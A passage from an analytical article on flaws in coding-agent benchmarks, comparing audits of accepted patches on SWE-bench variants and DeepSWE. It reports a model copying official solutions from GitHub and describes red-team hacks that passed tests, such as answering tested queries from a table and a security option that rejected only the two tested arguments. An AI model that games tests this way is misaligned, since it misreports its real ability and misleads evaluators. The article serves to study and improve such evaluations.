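The benchmark now blocks agents' internet access and grades each patch in a clean container. In an earlier round, one model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. On the revised benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and the weakest of 11 systems solves 87.2%.

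These repairs mainly helped correct patches pass. The main defect was a faulty grading setup in 247 of the 480 tasks, an unstated test requirement in 141, and weak tests in only 34. The engineers wrote no new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests. The final check confirmed that every gold patch passes and every empty patch fails, but it gives little evidence of how the tests grade partly correct patches.

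Rajan later attacked 100 of the 642 tasks with Sonnet 5.5, once showing it only what an agent sees and once showing it the tests as well. On 23 tasks, at least one of the two attacks succeeded. One hack answered the tested queries from a table, and another implemented a security option that rejected only the two tested arguments. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed but the probes didn't show whether it was wrong. Many of the suites would therefore reward a policy that learned to cheat. The 23% isn't an estimate of how many successes on the leaderboard are false, because the attacker was trying to cheat.

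### Testing each accepted patch

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits patches that agents have already submitted. For each patch, GPT-5.5 splits the task's instructions into separate requirements, looks for any that the patch might violate and writes tests for them. A test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch. A second agent then checks that the instructions ask for the tested behaviour, and rejects tests that only copy a choice made in the reference solution.

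The system refuted 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches (34.4%). The rate varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, original version | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

Many of the refuted patches are clearly wrong. One task required a music server to store the paths of album images in its database. The patch never created the column for them, but it passed because the only graded test checked whether the program found the image files.

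DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks with hand-written tests, was meant to avoid weak suites, yet it has one of the highest rates. Long instructions may be part of the reason. If a task has 30 separate requirements and an agent misses each one 2% of the time, 45% of its patches will miss at least one.

Some requirements are only implied, and readers can disagree about them. Yao and colleagues treat an implied requirement as ambiguous if more than half of the models with accepted patches miss it, and they don't penalize patches for missing it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks have ambiguous instructions. The rule can excuse a real mistake. If the instructions said only "leap year" and most models forgot that years divisible by 400 are leap years, the requirement would count as ambiguous.

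### Why the estimates for DeepSWE differ

Rajan also audited accepted DeepSWE patches, and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 as wrong (0.9%). The two audits differ in almost every respect:

| | Yao and colleagues | Rajan |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches |
| Accepted patches | 2,848 | 1,344 |
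| Tasks | 113 | 103 |
| Search | an agent writes tests for faults it suspects in each patch | a model writes probes that compare each patch with the reference |
| A patch counts as wrong if | a test passes on the reference and fails on the patch, and one model finds the test fair | it differs from the reference on a stated requirement, and three model reviews call it wrong |
| Result | 43.5% | 0.9% |

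The confirmation rule probably explains most of the gap. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches (40.3%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the 43.5%. Two models then reviewed those patches independently, and only 47 were marked wrong by both. A stricter model review confirmed that 12 of the 47 were wrong, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

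Requiring three reviews to agree also removes some real errors. If each reviewer independently recognised 80% of them, all three would agree on about half, and the true rate would be nearly 2%. A true rate of 43.5% would fall to 0.9% only if each reviewer recognised about 27% of the errors. It seems more likely that the reviewers considered many of the differences too minor to make a patch wrong, whereas Yao and colleagues refute a patch if it fails any requirement.

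Rajan attacked 112 DeepSWE tasks and found nine hackable, then audited accepted patches on the 103 tasks "not already fixed or excluded". If the nine omitted tasks are the hackable ones, the audit left out the tasks whose tests were most likely to accept wrong patches.

Yao and colleagues' results depend heavily on method. A reduced version of their system audits three patches per task and runs the tests it finds on all the others. On DeepSWE, it refuted 64.0% of the 2,848 accepted patches, but the full audit had refuted only about half of those (roughly 900 patches, or 32% of the total). At least one of the two versions refuted 76%. Sharing tests also applies any unfair test to every patch for the same task. In one case, all 30 audited patches failed a test that depended on an unclear definition in the instructions. SWE-ABS, which writes its tests before seeing any patches, rejected 8.6%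 of the same 2,848 patches.

The 0.9% is a lower bound on wrong patches among the successes Rajan checked. Each of the 12 patches fails a test that the reference passes, which is strong enough evidence to report it to the benchmark's maintainers as an error. The 43.5% is how often an automated reader judges that a patch misses something the instructions require. It helps find tasks that need better tests or clearer instructions, but it is weak grounds for lowering the agents' success rate on DeepSWE from 45.7% to 25.8%, as Yao and colleagues do. Engineers could narrow the range by judging a random sample of the patches on which the two rules disagree.
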